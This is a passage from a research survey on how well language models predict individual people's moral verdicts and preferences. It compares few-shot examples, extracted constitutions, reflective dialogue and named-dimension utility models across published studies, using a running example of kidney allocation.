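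Sorensen and Choi then removed one component at a time. On irony, the full system was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most common label. With one example instead of about 16, the error rose to 30.5%. Without training on the competition's data, it rose to 31.6%, the same as the baseline. Removing the person's demographics raised it only to 29.5%. On sarcasm, the examples and the training again mattered, and demographics made no difference.

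Examples and fine-tuning can therefore work together. The test was easier in one way than the one in the value-profile study, because the same people appeared in the training and test data. The system may have learned some of their habits during training, as well as from the prompt.

Sorensen and Choi did not test written profiles, so the win does not show that raw examples would have beaten profiles. In his dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), Sorensen recommends profiles because they are interpretable and steerable, but describes the example-based system as the state of the art for modeling individual judgments. This fits his earlier results, in which profiles came close to raw examples on every large dataset but never did better.

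## Extracted principles: how much the model that applies them supplies

The value-profile study fine-tuned its decoder on half of the raters before testing it on the rest. Without such training, the list of principles has to be applied by an ordinary chatbot, which already favors some answers over others. If the chatbot's predictions match a person's verdicts, the match may come from the list or from the chatbot's defaults.

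Most research on this problem uses choices between two chatbot answers to the same prompt. Companies collect these choices in large numbers to train and rank their models. The choices are not moral judgments, but experiments with them show in detail what happens when one model writes principles and another applies them.

### From choices to a constitution

The algorithm in *Inverse Constitutional AI* looks for the n principles that best reproduce a set of choices, in five steps:

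1. Generate candidates. A language model reads one pair of answers and the person's choice, then suggests short rules that might explain it. By default it does this twice for each pair, and one of the two prompts asks for rules that select bad qualities.
2. Cluster them. A program converts each rule into numbers that represent its meaning and groups similar rules.
3. Remove duplicates. The program keeps one rule from each group, chosen at random.
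4. Test each rule. A language model applies every remaining rule to every pair and records a vote for one answer or the other, or marks the rule as irrelevant.
5. Filter. The program drops rules that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keeps the top n.

Testing and filtering matter most. When the researchers replaced both steps with random selection, accuracy on an artificial dataset fell from 87% to 52%. But no step rewrites a rule, so the final list can be no better than the candidate rules. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found some candidates that were far too narrow, including one about engaging with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They changed the prompt to ask for more general rules and kept the rule closest to the center of each group instead of a random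 one.

### The same model with no constitution

A constitution helps prediction only if the model applying it predicts better with it than without it. *Inverse Constitutional AI* tests this on AlpacaEval, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers. The researchers extracted constitutions from the majority's choices on 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. A second test reversed all the choices to see whether principles could make a model pick answers it would normally reject. A third used 30 artificial pairs that followed three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs.

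| Choices to predict | Executor | No constitution | Extracted constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36% | 39% |
| Arbitrary rules | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38% | 87% |

On the original AlpacaEval choices, GPT-4o scored 68% with the extracted principles and slightly higher with none. It scored 69% when it made up its own principles for each pair without seeing any human choices, so the 68% alone is not evidence that the extracted principles helped.

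The reversed choices show that principles can override a model's defaults, but perhaps only crudely. Reversing each of GPT-4o's default answers would have scored 72%, more than GPT-4o scored with the constitution. The researchers suspect that a few contrary principles can make a model oppose its usual preferences even on pairs that the principles don't cover. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly improved when given the same constitutions as GPT-4o. The large gain on the arbitrary rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tested those constitutions on the same pairs they had extracted them from.

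Removing the constitution also changes the prompt, so Henneking and Beger used a constitution of irrelevant principles, about things like cats and dogs, as their control. On 500 pairs in which people had picked the less harmful answer, the original algorithm's principles scored 60.7% and the irrelevant ones 56.6%. Guessing would score 50%, so more than half of the improvement over guessing remained with the irrelevant principles. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so even the 4-point difference between them is uncertain. Two improved versions of the algorithm scored 60.6% and 60.8%.

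The extracted principles did much better on artificial pairs that followed five known principles, with 92.0% against 62.5% for the irrelevant list. The irrelevant rules gave the executor no reason to prefer either answer, and its instructions were to set aside any judgment beyond the listed rules, so it should have scored about 50%. Henneking and Beger suspect that it still avoided the harmful answers.

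### Constitutions for single users

*Inverse Constitutional AI* includes one small experiment on individuals, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. The researchers picked two users with different preferences, extracted three principles from each user's choices, and had GPT-4o apply both lists to both users.

| Choices to predict | User's own constitution | No constitution | Other user's constitution |
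|---|---|---|---|
| User A (12 choices) | 93.1% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| User B (9 choices) | 94.4% | 88.9% | 79.6% |

Each constitution worked best for its own user, but GPT-4o already matched 10 of user A's 12 choices and 8 of user B's 9 with no constitution. With the user's own constitution, it matched about one more choice for A and half a choice more for B, averaged over six runs. It still scored around 80% with the other user's constitution, which reflects how much the two users and GPT-4o already agreed.

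The researchers had too few choices to hold any out for testing, so the results show that three principles can describe a dozen choices, but not that they can predict new ones.

The same paper compares two groups of people from different regions in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 21 language models. Group A's constitution matched 77% of group A's choices, compared with 58% without a constitution and 50% with group B's. Group B's constitution matched 61% of group B's choices, compared with 57% without a constitution and 38% with group A's. The differences are larger here, but the researchers selected only pairs in which group A favored Mistral-7b or group B rejected Llama-2-7b, so a principle such as "prefer the more concise answer" could succeed by describing Mistral's style. This experiment had no held-out choices either.

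### Who turns principles into a choice

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* divides the work among three roles. A discoverer writes principles from the choices. For each pair of answers, an annotator decides whether each principle applies and, if so, which answer it favors. An executor combines these decisions into one choice. A chatbot given the whole list of principles and both answers does the annotator's and executor's work in one step, so nobody can see how it weighed the principles.

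The researchers compared this kind of executor with simple, visible rules. They used three datasets (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM) and six language models, giving 18 combinations. For each combination, they selected 30 principles and tested several executors on held-out choices.

| Executor | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the full list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
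| Majority vote of the principles | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Many small decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Most accurate principle that applies | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the language model was 3.8 points more accurate than the majority vote, and the two made the same choice on only 73.4% of pairs. Each pair has two options, so whenever the two methods disagreed, one was right and the other wrong. The language model was right and the vote wrong on about 15.2% of all pairs, while the vote was right and the model wrong on about 11.4%, so the model's losses from departing from the vote offset most of its gains.

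The language model's remaining advantage over the majority rule need not come from a better understanding of the principles. Half of the principles that one model, DeepSeek v3.1, extracted from AlpacaEval applied to fewer than 1 in 200 of the training pairs. If no principle applies, or the votes are tied, a language model can fall back on its own preferences, while the majority rule defaults to answer A, which is no better than a coin flip.

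A language model that relied mostly on its defaults would do about equally well on the training pairs and on new ones. The results are consistent with this. The language model's accuracy fell only from 66.4% on the training pairs to 64.5% on new ones, while the majority vote's fell from 69.5% to 60.7%. Part of the difference arose because the researchers had chosen the 30 principles to suit the majority vote.

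The refined principles came from a procedure that discards weak candidates early and rewrites mediocre ones. They raised the language model's accuracy by only 1 point but the majority vote's by about 4, and agreement between the two methods rose to 78.4%. The language model may have been compensating for a poor list. With a better list, a person could count the votes by hand and lose little accuracy, though the two methods would still disagree on more than a fifth of the pairs.

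A decision tree is also easy to read, but it is badly suited to counting votes. The paper proves that, when d is odd, a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote of d principles exactly. For 29 principles, that is at least 16,384. A tree small enough to read therefore has to ignore most of the principles.

### When principles conflict

Suppose a model extracts three principles from Ruth's twenty visible kidney choices. In a hidden pair, patient A is 60, has two children and has five drinks a week. Patient B is 35, has no dependents and has one drink a week.

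| Principle | Correct on visible pairs where it applies | Vote on the hidden pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the patient with dependents | 9 of 10 | A |
| Prefer the younger patient if the gap exceeds ten years | 8 of 11 | B |
| Prefer the patient who drinks less | 10 of 16 | B |

The principles about dependents and age conflict with each other. A majority vote chooses B by two votes to one, while an executor that follows the most accurate applicable principle chooses A. Both apply Ruth's list correctly, because it has no rule for settling conflicts.

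A language model might choose either patient. If it tends to favor the young, it may pick B. When Ruth also picked B, her principles will seem to have predicted her choice, though the preference came from the model. The wording of a principle can also be ambiguous before the votes are combined. If the last principle began "If the patients are otherwise level", the annotator would have to decide whether an advantage in dependents and a disadvantage in age make two patients level.

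Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often principles conflict. They had GPT-4o apply 21 principles from a public consultation to two datasets of choices about safe chatbot answers. At least two principles disagreed on 15 to 20% of the answer pairs. On the rest, either all the principles that applied favored the same answer or none applied. The model applying the principles can follow its own preferences both when they conflict and when none applies.

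For any two principles c and c′, the researchers measure a person's priorities as

priority of c over c′ = share of conflicts between c and c′ in which the person's choice agrees with c.

Suppose the principle about dependents conflicts with the one about age in four of the visible pairs. If Ruth chose the patient with dependents in three of them, the priority of the first principle over the second would be 0.75. An executor could use such numbers instead of its own judgment. Buyl and colleagues found that the priorities of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed substantially from those in the human choices. A model that has to resolve conflicts by itself may therefore resolve them differently from the people it is supposed to predict.

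When all the applicable principles favored the same option, people still chose the other one in 28.9% of pairs in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) interprets these choices as people misreading or ignoring the principles, and concludes that written principles can differ from those people enforce in practice. The choices could also mean that the list lacks a consideration that mattered to people, or that GPT-4o misapplied the principles. GPT-4o's own choices went against the unanimous principles less than 1% of the time, but it had also decided what the principles implied.

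### Different readings of the same principle

A majority vote removes the executor's discretion, but the votes still depend on the annotator. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, each of the six models applied the same sample of principles to the same pairs. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed 72% of the time on which answer it favored. Repeated runs of a single model agreed 81% of the time, so inconsistency within models explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. Refining the principles raised agreement between models only to 73%.

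Agreement was higher among the stronger models. GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with one another 78 to 80% of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model, agreed with them only 65 to 67% of the time. Strong models may therefore interpret a principle in much the same way. This would make predictions more stable, but it wouldn't show that Ruth means the same thing by the principle.

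In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), five open models judged whether chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from the constitution of Anthropic's Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. Fairly low rates of individual dissent could produce that result. If each model independently departed from the usual reading just 13% of the time, at least one of the five would dissent in about half of the conversations. But for two rules, including one about indicating "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model dissented in more than 85% of the conversations.

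The models also differed in how broadly they applied the rules. A rule against harm might cover only physical injury, or hurt feelings as well. He and colleagues took the five rules that caused the most disagreement and tested twelve instructions for interpreting them, modeled on those that courts use. The instructions usually made the models more consistent, although the most helpful one varied from rule to rule. Ruth could add similar guidance to her list, for example by stating whether "dependents" includes an elderly parent.

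A constitution can keep much of its effect when another model applies it. *Inverse Constitutional AI* gave two Claude models the best constitution that GPT-4o had written for the reversed AlpacaEval choices. Claude 3 Opus improved from 24% to 59% and Claude 3 Haiku from 37% to 60%, compared with 26% to 70% for GPT-4o itself. But this is an easy test of transfer, because the constitution only had to reverse the models' usual preferences.

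### Different principles with the same accuracy

The model that extracts the principles also affects what the list contains. On PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o mini each applied the principles they had extracted themselves, and scored 65.7% and 66.0% on new choices. DeepSeek's list included showing an understanding of the user's concern and covering several sides of a conflict, while GPT-4o mini's included inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice about cash flow. Nearly equal accuracy can't show which list, if either, describes what people cared about.

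*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wrote a sentence containing two nonsense words. Both answers politely asked what it meant. The annotator preferred the longer answer and explained in writing that the other seemed snarky and dismissive. From the choice alone, a model might instead infer a principle about detail.

Bell and colleagues therefore extracted principles from people's written reasons and combined them with general principles that other people had proposed for AI. Participants preferred the resulting constitution to one extracted from choices alone. Because the new constitution also included the general principles, the result doesn't show how much the reasons contributed. People may also approve of a constitution that predicts their choices badly.

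### Controls for the executor's opinions

The accuracy of a constitution belongs to the principles and the executor together. To separate their contributions, a researcher has to keep the executor fixed and change the list. With E as the executor, the simplest comparison is

gain from Ruth's principles = accuracy(E with her list) − accuracy(E with an empty list).

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* reports no score for an empty list of principles, so its 64.5% can't show how much the principles helped. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o scored 64.1% with the original principles and 68.0% with the refined ones. In the earlier study, GPT-4o scored 73% with no constitution. The test pairs and prompts differed between the two studies, but the principles may well have added nothing on AlpacaEval.

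As with few-shot prompting, a person's principles could improve predictions over an empty list without capturing anything specific to that person, since anyone's principles for allocating kidneys would lead the model to consider age, drinking and dependents. Comparing against another person's list controls for this, but the wrong list may make predictions worse, as the wrong history did in the news task, which would inflate the gain. User B's own constitution beat user A's by 14.8 points but beat no constitution by only 5.6. A study therefore needs to compare against both an empty list and another person's list, preferably using lists from many other people.

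Reversing the choices tests whether the model that applies the principles will follow them even when they contradict its usual judgments. For moral verdicts, a more realistic test would use people who hold unpopular views. If accuracy falls sharply for these people even though the principles describe their views correctly, the model is probably substituting its own judgments for theirs.

Researchers can also run several executors on the same list. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* suggests flagging cases where their predictions differ for people to inspect. Researchers could then ask Ruth about the 60-year-old parent and the 35-year-old, and her answer would settle a conflict that the list left open. Agreement among executors is less informative, because models with similar training may share defaults.

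### From chatbot answers to moral verdicts

Choices between chatbot answers depend heavily on style. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed the ratings that 1,396 people gave in PRISM. The ratings were associated at least as strongly with features such as length, formatting and refusals to answer as with text measures of the qualities people had been asked about beforehand, such as factuality and safety. A constitution that predicts these choices may reflect a taste for long answers or bulleted lists.

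The data also contain little about each person, with a median of six conversations each in Chen and colleagues' analysis. People differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, but six conversations were too few to estimate one person's preference well. Personal information improved the prediction of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better pooled model improved it by 1.11 points.

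We therefore can't use the percentages in these studies to estimate how well principles would predict Ruth's moral verdicts. Pooling people's judgments could make the task harder, because one list has to cover both people who like long answers and people who like short ones. Some conflicts between principles may be disagreements between people, which a list for one person would avoid. But Ruth's twenty verdicts contain little evidence about which principles she puts first. If principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of them, as in the safety data, only three or four would show how she settles conflicts.

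The problem of the executor also applies to moral principles, because a list of them leaves conflicts and vague words for the executor to resolve. The problem may be harder to notice with moral verdicts, because language models' ratings of moral scenarios closely track average opinion. An executor that ignored Ruth's list would still be right whenever she agreed with most people. Its own ratings would cause the most errors in cases where she disagrees with them.

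## Experiments with participants: stated reasons added to choices

A person's verdicts often don't show which consideration decided them, so a model that writes or applies principles has to guess from its assumptions about people in general. If Ruth decides that a kidney should go to a younger patient with children, she could say whether age or dependents mattered. Her answer would add information about her that her verdict doesn't contain. It could also mislead, because people don't always judge by the rules they report. Several groups of researchers have therefore collected both reasons and verdicts from the same people and checked how well each predicts verdicts on new cases.

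### Self-written rules against learned models

In 2019, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues had people express their views on one moral problem both as rules and as choices, for the *WeBuildAI* project. The participants were staff, volunteers, donors and recipients of 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that delivers surplus food to organizations such as shelters and food pantries. The charity wanted an algorithm to help decide who gets each donation, which meant weighing recipients' need against the distance volunteers would have to drive.

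Each participant first made 40 to 50 choices between two recipients, which differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since their last donation. The researchers fitted a linear utility model to those choices, much like the one for Ruth's kidney choices. In a later session, participants wrote their own scoring rule by assigning points to each feature. Thirteen of them then made another 50 to 100 choices to retrain their fitted model. The researchers tested each participant's fitted model and scoring rule on 50 new comparisons.

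Fourteen people completed the test. On average, the learned models matched 83% of their choices and the self-written rules matched 78%. The learned model was more accurate for ten people and the written rule for three, with one tie. The gap could be large in either direction. For one member of the charity's staff, the learned model scored 92% and the rule 68%, while for one volunteer, the model scored 56% and the rule 80%.

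Many participants built their learned model last, so it had the advantage of reflecting their most recent views. Writing a rule also changed how some people chose. One volunteer had sometimes favored large organizations and sometimes small ones, then decided while writing the rule that size should not matter, and used the next round of choices to test that decision. Some of the learned model's accuracy may therefore come from the rule-writing that preceded it. Lee and colleagues don't claim that either kind of model is more accurate in general.

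People can also write bad rules because they don't foresee the cases the rules will have to cover. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, asked people which email addresses a website should accept. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". On this task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with people's written instructions than without them, though the difference may be noise.

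### Reflective dialogue

A language model could bring up difficult cases that people can't foresee. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes and then predict their verdicts on new cases from the transcript. One of the three topics was when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 asked one participant about feeding a starving child, and another about stealing from a large corporation that wouldn't notice the loss.

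The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of subject and method. On the bread cases, GPT-4 predicted significantly better with the transcripts than it had zero-shot, before any conversation. Its default opinion can't explain this improvement, but the transcripts may have taught it about the task in general rather than about each person. Questioning people had no significant advantage over having them write a short paragraph by themselves. The moral part of the study did not include a predictor that learned from people's verdicts on ready-made cases, so it can't show whether a conversation improves predictions more than plain verdicts do.

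Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, come closer to answering this. Their system conducts a reflective dialogue, a conversation meant to help a person work out her standard as well as state it. It has four steps:

1. A program groups a large pool of scenarios by similarity and picks a typical one from each group, so that the person sees varied cases.
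2. She judges each of these scenarios and explains her verdict in one to three sentences.
3. A language model guesses which features she relies on and suggests others she could consider. She responds, and can go back and revise her explanations.
4. The program finds the new scenario on which its own prediction is least certain, and asks her to explain her verdict on that one too.

The program measures its uncertainty about a scenario as

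uncertainty = 1 − |p(yes) − p(no)|,

where the two terms are the probabilities that the language model gives to each verdict. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 produce an uncertainty of 0.90, while 0.95 and 0.05 produce 0.10.

The whole transcript then goes into the prompt of a language model, which predicts the person's verdicts on further scenarios. This is few-shot prompting with reasons added. The predictor still receives the verdicts the person explained, so there is no text bottleneck.

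#### Two studies with opposite rankings

In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched clips of a simple computer world and judged whether a character behaved "respectfully". The world is a grid of 36 squares, divided into four orchards with one owner each. The characters can move around the grid, pick apples and collect garbage, and they sometimes enter one another's orchards.

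In the second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In one dilemma, the car can continue straight and hit four girls and a female doctor who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and hit four boys and a male doctor who are crossing legally.

After the dialogue, every participant in a study judged the same 50 scenarios, and the researchers used 20 of each person's verdicts for testing. They compared a prompt containing the full transcript with one containing explained examples but no reflective discussion. They also trained small neural networks on the other 30 verdicts, either from one person (the individual model) or from everyone in the study (the pooled model). For the first study, the researchers report balanced accuracy because one verdict was much more common than the other.

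| Predictor | Input from each person | Respect: balanced accuracy | Car dilemmas: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 4 or 6 explained examples, plus discussion | 68% | 65% |
| Explained examples only | 4 or 6 explained examples | 59% | 53% |
| Individual model | 30 verdicts | 59% | 79% |
| Pooled model | 30 verdicts | 48% | 77% |

(The language models used four examples per person in the first study and six in the second.)

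Reflective dialogue beat explained examples in both studies, by 9 points in the first (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and by 12 in the second (4 to 27). The second interval is wide because that study had only nine participants. Dialogue was the best method for predicting judgments of respect, ahead of the trained models, but on the car dilemmas it was 14 points behind the individual model and 12 behind the pooled one.

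### Why the ranking reversed

Blair and colleagues explain the reversal mainly by how much the participants agreed. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Kappa was 0.336 for respect and 0.460 for the car dilemmas. If both verdicts had been equally common, two participants would have agreed on about 67% of the clips and 73% of the dilemmas.

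Participants' reasons also overlapped less in the first study than in the car study. The researchers identified twelve features that participants in the first study used to judge respect. One person considered only whether the character stayed in its own orchard, three people used seven features each, and only two participants used the same set. In the car study, eight of nine participants considered the number of deaths, and eight considered whether pedestrians were obeying the signal. When people judge by similar standards, other people's verdicts help predict Ruth's, which favors a pooled model.

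Disagreement can't fully explain the pooled model's 48%, though. A kappa of 0.336 is well above zero, so the participants shared some opinions about respect. If the verdicts had been equally common, predicting the majority verdict on each clip would have been right at least 67% of the time. The verdicts were unbalanced, so that figure is only a guide, but a pooled model that had learned the shared opinion should have done better than 48%, which is no better than a coin flip. It learned from 630 verdicts, but they covered at most 50 different clips. The study doesn't report how often the majority verdict on each clip would have been right, so the dialogue's 68% may be no better than that.

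#### What the trained models received

The other part of the explanation is the form of the input. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), a longer, earlier version of the same work, reports that the neural networks in the respect study received the raw positions of the characters, apples and garbage at every step, so a 30-step clip became more than 3,000 numbers. An individual model had to learn from 30 such clips that some patterns in the numbers amount to trespassing.

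The language model received the same clips as text, with a small map of each step and notes on important events. One example begins by stating that the main character is in its own orchard. Participants used this feature most often, and the language model could read it directly, while the neural networks had to work it out from coordinates.

In the car study, the neural networks had the easier input. They received each dilemma as 26 hand-chosen numerical features covering the crossing signal, the number of characters, and how many of each type would be hit under each option. These features are close to the considerations participants mentioned, so the networks only had to weight them.

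The researchers also trained networks on pictures of the dilemmas. The individual model's accuracy then fell from 79% to 67%, close to the dialogue's 65%, while the pooled model's stayed at 77%. Most of the individual model's lead over the dialogue therefore depended on being given the right features in advance. Pooling made up for the harder input because nine people's verdicts gave the network more to learn from.

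Even with the hand-chosen features, the individual model was only 2 points better than the pooled one, and their confidence intervals overlap (74 to 84% and 75 to 78%). This is little evidence that fitting a model to each person improved predictions. Almost everything the models could predict about these dilemmas seems to have been shared across the group.

#### Few examples, but not less time

The dialogue took participants longer on average than judging all 50 clips, even though it used only four or six examples and the trained models used 30. In the first study, participants spent an average of 16 minutes on the dialogue and less than 14 minutes judging the clips. In the second, the dialogue took over 18 minutes and the 50 verdicts about 12. If the aim is to save Ruth's time, collecting 30 plain verdicts would be quicker. The dialogue makes more sense when suitable cases are scarce, or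 when Ruth also wants to think through her views.

The language model was GPT-3.5, which was already old in 2025. Given explained examples, it scored 53% on the car dilemmas. That is barely above guessing, and it is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the same prompt. Blair and colleagues also report no zero-shot score, so we can't tell how much of the dialogue's 65% came from GPT-3.5's default answers to the dilemmas.

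It is also unclear what the dialogue was compared with. According to the 2024 version, the comparison prompt contained only the examples that people explained before they reflected, so the full transcript would have had at least one extra example, chosen because the model was uncertain about it. The 2025 version applies both procedures for choosing examples to the comparison prompt as well, but reports the same accuracies. If the 2024 description is right, some of the 9 and 12 points may come from the extra example rather than from reflection.

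#### Verdicts that change during the conversation

Participants judged the 50 test scenarios after the dialogue, and by then some had changed their minds. Seven of the 21 people in the respect study revised their explanations. In interviews, several said their idea of respect had become more complex, and some attributed this to features the language model had suggested.

This makes the 9-point gain harder to interpret. The discussion may have brought out reasons the person already had. It may also have updated explanations she no longer agreed with. Or it may have led her to judge by features the model had just mentioned, which would make her easier for that model to predict. Revising a view after considering alternatives is the purpose of reflective equilibrium, but a predictor that does well on Ruth's verdicts after such a conversation may do worse on those she would have given without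 it.

A control group can test for such changes. Li and colleagues compared people whom GPT-4 had questioned with people who had only written a paragraph, and found that similar shares of both groups answered "yes" to each test question. This is some evidence against a change, but it is not conclusive, because group shares stay the same if equal numbers of people change their minds in opposite directions. The result also may not apply to the system built by Blair and colleagues, which proposed specific features for people to adopt, whereas GPT-4 asked questions.

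### Weights with names

In a conversation, people can give any reason they like, but a language model determines how the reasons combine. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) restricts the reasons to a fixed vocabulary and combines them with a formula. The method uses a language model to name the dimensions on which moral choices differ, then fits a weight to each dimension from one person's choices.

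To find the dimensions, the language model reads 100 pairs of actions and lists five reasons someone might choose each action. It merges similar reasons into themes and condenses the themes into dimensions, each with a description of its low and high ends. The researchers used ten dimensions for moral dilemmas: moral integrity, social harmony, informality, adherence to tradition, efficiency, privacy, financial prudence, decisiveness, creativity and preference for structure.

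For each dimension, the language model then compares many pairs of actions and judges which action in each pair ranks higher. A statistical model converts these judgments into a score for each action. Separately, an embedding model turns the text of each action into 4,096 numbers that represent its meaning. For each dimension, a regression finds the direction in those numbers that best tracks the scores. A new action's position on all ten dimensions can then be computed from its text.

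If s₁ to s₁₀ are an action's positions and θ₁ to θ₁₀ are a person's weights, her utility for the action is

u = θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + … + θ₁₀s₁₀.

A logit model turns the difference between two utilities into a probability, as with the kidney patients, but here a language model chose the features. Suppose Ruth is asked whether a nurse should report a friend's mistake. Reporting scores 0.8 higher than staying silent on moral integrity, 0.5 lower on privacy and 0.6 lower on social harmony. If Ruth's weights for these are 2.0, 0.4 and 1.0, the difference in utility is 1.6 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.8, and the model gives reporting a probability of 0.69.

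The weights settle conflicts between considerations, which a list of principles often leaves to the executor. Ruth may still disagree with the language model about where an action belongs on a dimension. She could think that integrity requires loyalty to the friend, which the model cannot represent. The choice of dimensions is also questionable, because the researchers kept the ten from a larger pool along which the texts of the actions varied most, and these may not be the ten that matter most to people's judgments. The list includes financial prudence but has no separate dimension for harm or fairness.

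#### Turning edits into a prior

The program also lets people correct what it infers. After each choice, it displays statements about the three dimensions on which the two options differ most, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group of participants could keep or delete each statement. A second group could change each statement's strength on a five-level scale from "downplay" to "prioritize". A third group saw no statements.

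Each statement has a numerical value, negative for "downplay" and positive for "prioritize". The program averages the values for each dimension over all the choices where that dimension appeared, counting a deleted statement as zero. If moral integrity appears four times, with values of +2, +2, −1 and +1, its average is 1.0. If Ruth deletes the negative statement, the average rises to 1.25.

After rescaling, these averages form a prior, θ̄, an estimate of her weights that the program combines with the evidence from her choices. It looks for the weights θ that minimize

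−Σ log P(her choice) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

The first term is the log loss on the choices she made. The second keeps the weights small to limit overfitting to a few choices. The third pulls the weights toward her edits, and μ sets how strongly. When μ is zero, the edits have no effect.

### How much the names and edits help

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on 450 people, who each made 20 choices about everyday moral dilemmas. They measured accuracy by hiding one choice at a time and predicting it from the others. A parallel study had 449 people choose between films, with dimensions such as emotional depth and humor. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

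| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding keep-or-delete edits | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding five-level edits | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The random dimensions were ten arbitrary directions in the same 4,096 numbers, so they are a weak baseline. Principal components are a stronger one because they are the ten directions that capture the most variation among the texts, whether or not they mean anything to a reader. In the moral dilemmas, they captured about 26% of the variation, compared with 15% for the named dimensions. Yet the named dimensions predicted choices better than principal components on the dilemmas and about equally well on films, so making the dimensions readable did not reduce accuracy here.

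With few choices to learn from, the model with edits predicted much better than the model without them, but the two converged as choices accumulated. After three choices, the ten weights are still mostly undetermined, but the person has already responded to nine statements. For someone like Ruth, who has already given twenty verdicts, editing may not improve the predictions much.

The gains from edits also depended on how strongly the edits pulled the model's weights. The 4.5 and 2.3 points come from settings that the researchers chose afterwards, using data from other participants. The settings used during the experiment pulled the weights too strongly toward the edits, and the gains on moral dilemmas were 1.8 and 1.1 points, the second of which was not statistically significant. Choosing settings on other people's data is a fair way to estimate accuracy, but anyone who applies the method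 to a new subject would need a pilot study first.

#### The missing baselines

Every model in these comparisons learned one person's weights from scratch, and none was compared with a pooled model or a majority baseline. Some of the 8.1 points may therefore come from learning what nearly everyone thinks. Participants had to choose the action that was "more ethical or understandable", so most of them probably gave moral integrity a positive weight. A pooled model could include that information before it was trained on any of Ruth's choices.

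The researchers also didn't test few-shot prompting with the same choices. A language model given those choices as examples could use details of a dilemma that the ten dimensions miss, and its own information about common opinion. The results show that named dimensions are better than random ones for a small statistical model, but not that they are better than raw examples.

Simulations suggest that ten weights are hard to learn from 20 choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues simulated participants who cared about only two or three of the ten dimensions and chose exactly as the utility model assumes, with some randomness. On the moral dilemmas, the method predicted 56 to 59% of their choices without edits and about 62% with edits. Real people don't follow the model, so their weights are probably even harder to learn.

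### Preferring a summary that predicts no better

At the end of the experiment, participants who had edited statements compared two summaries of their preferences, one from the model with their edits and one from the model without them. In both studies, they preferred the summary from the model with edits. In the film study, people who could keep or delete statements preferred it by an average of 1.07 on a six-point scale centered on no preference, although their edits had not improved accuracy (the change was −0.7 points, indistinguishable from zero).

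The contrast is even clearer for the models that generated the summaries, with the settings used during the experiment. Edits improved their accuracy on films by only 0.1 points in the keep-or-delete group and 0.5 in the five-level group, and neither gain was significant. The preference for the edited summary was 1.07 and 1.37 in those groups, respectively. On the moral dilemmas, edits helped prediction more, but the preferences were weaker, at 0.47 and 0.64.

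One likely reason is that an edited summary repeats what the person has just told the program, while an unedited one may include a claim that she deleted a minute earlier. Her approval then shows that the program took her corrections into account, but not that the corrections describe how she chooses. Participants also rated the edited model's predictions as more accurate, but each rated only one prediction from each model.

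People can also knowingly reject the more accurate model. In the food donation project, Lee and colleagues showed participants both of their models without saying which was which, along with every test case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten of the 15 chose the learned model. Four of the others preferred their own rule because it gave the right weight to the factors they cared about, whereas the learned model included patterns they disagreed with, such as favoring larger organizations.

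The fifth participant, who worked for a recipient organization, kept his own rule even though it matched only 76% of his choices and the learned model matched 90%. Unlike the film viewers, he had seen how each model performed. He thought that policy should rest on principles rather than case-by-case decisions, and he didn't trust his own choices, so he didn't judge the models by how well they matched them. Ruth might do the same if she decided that some of her verdicts were mistakes.

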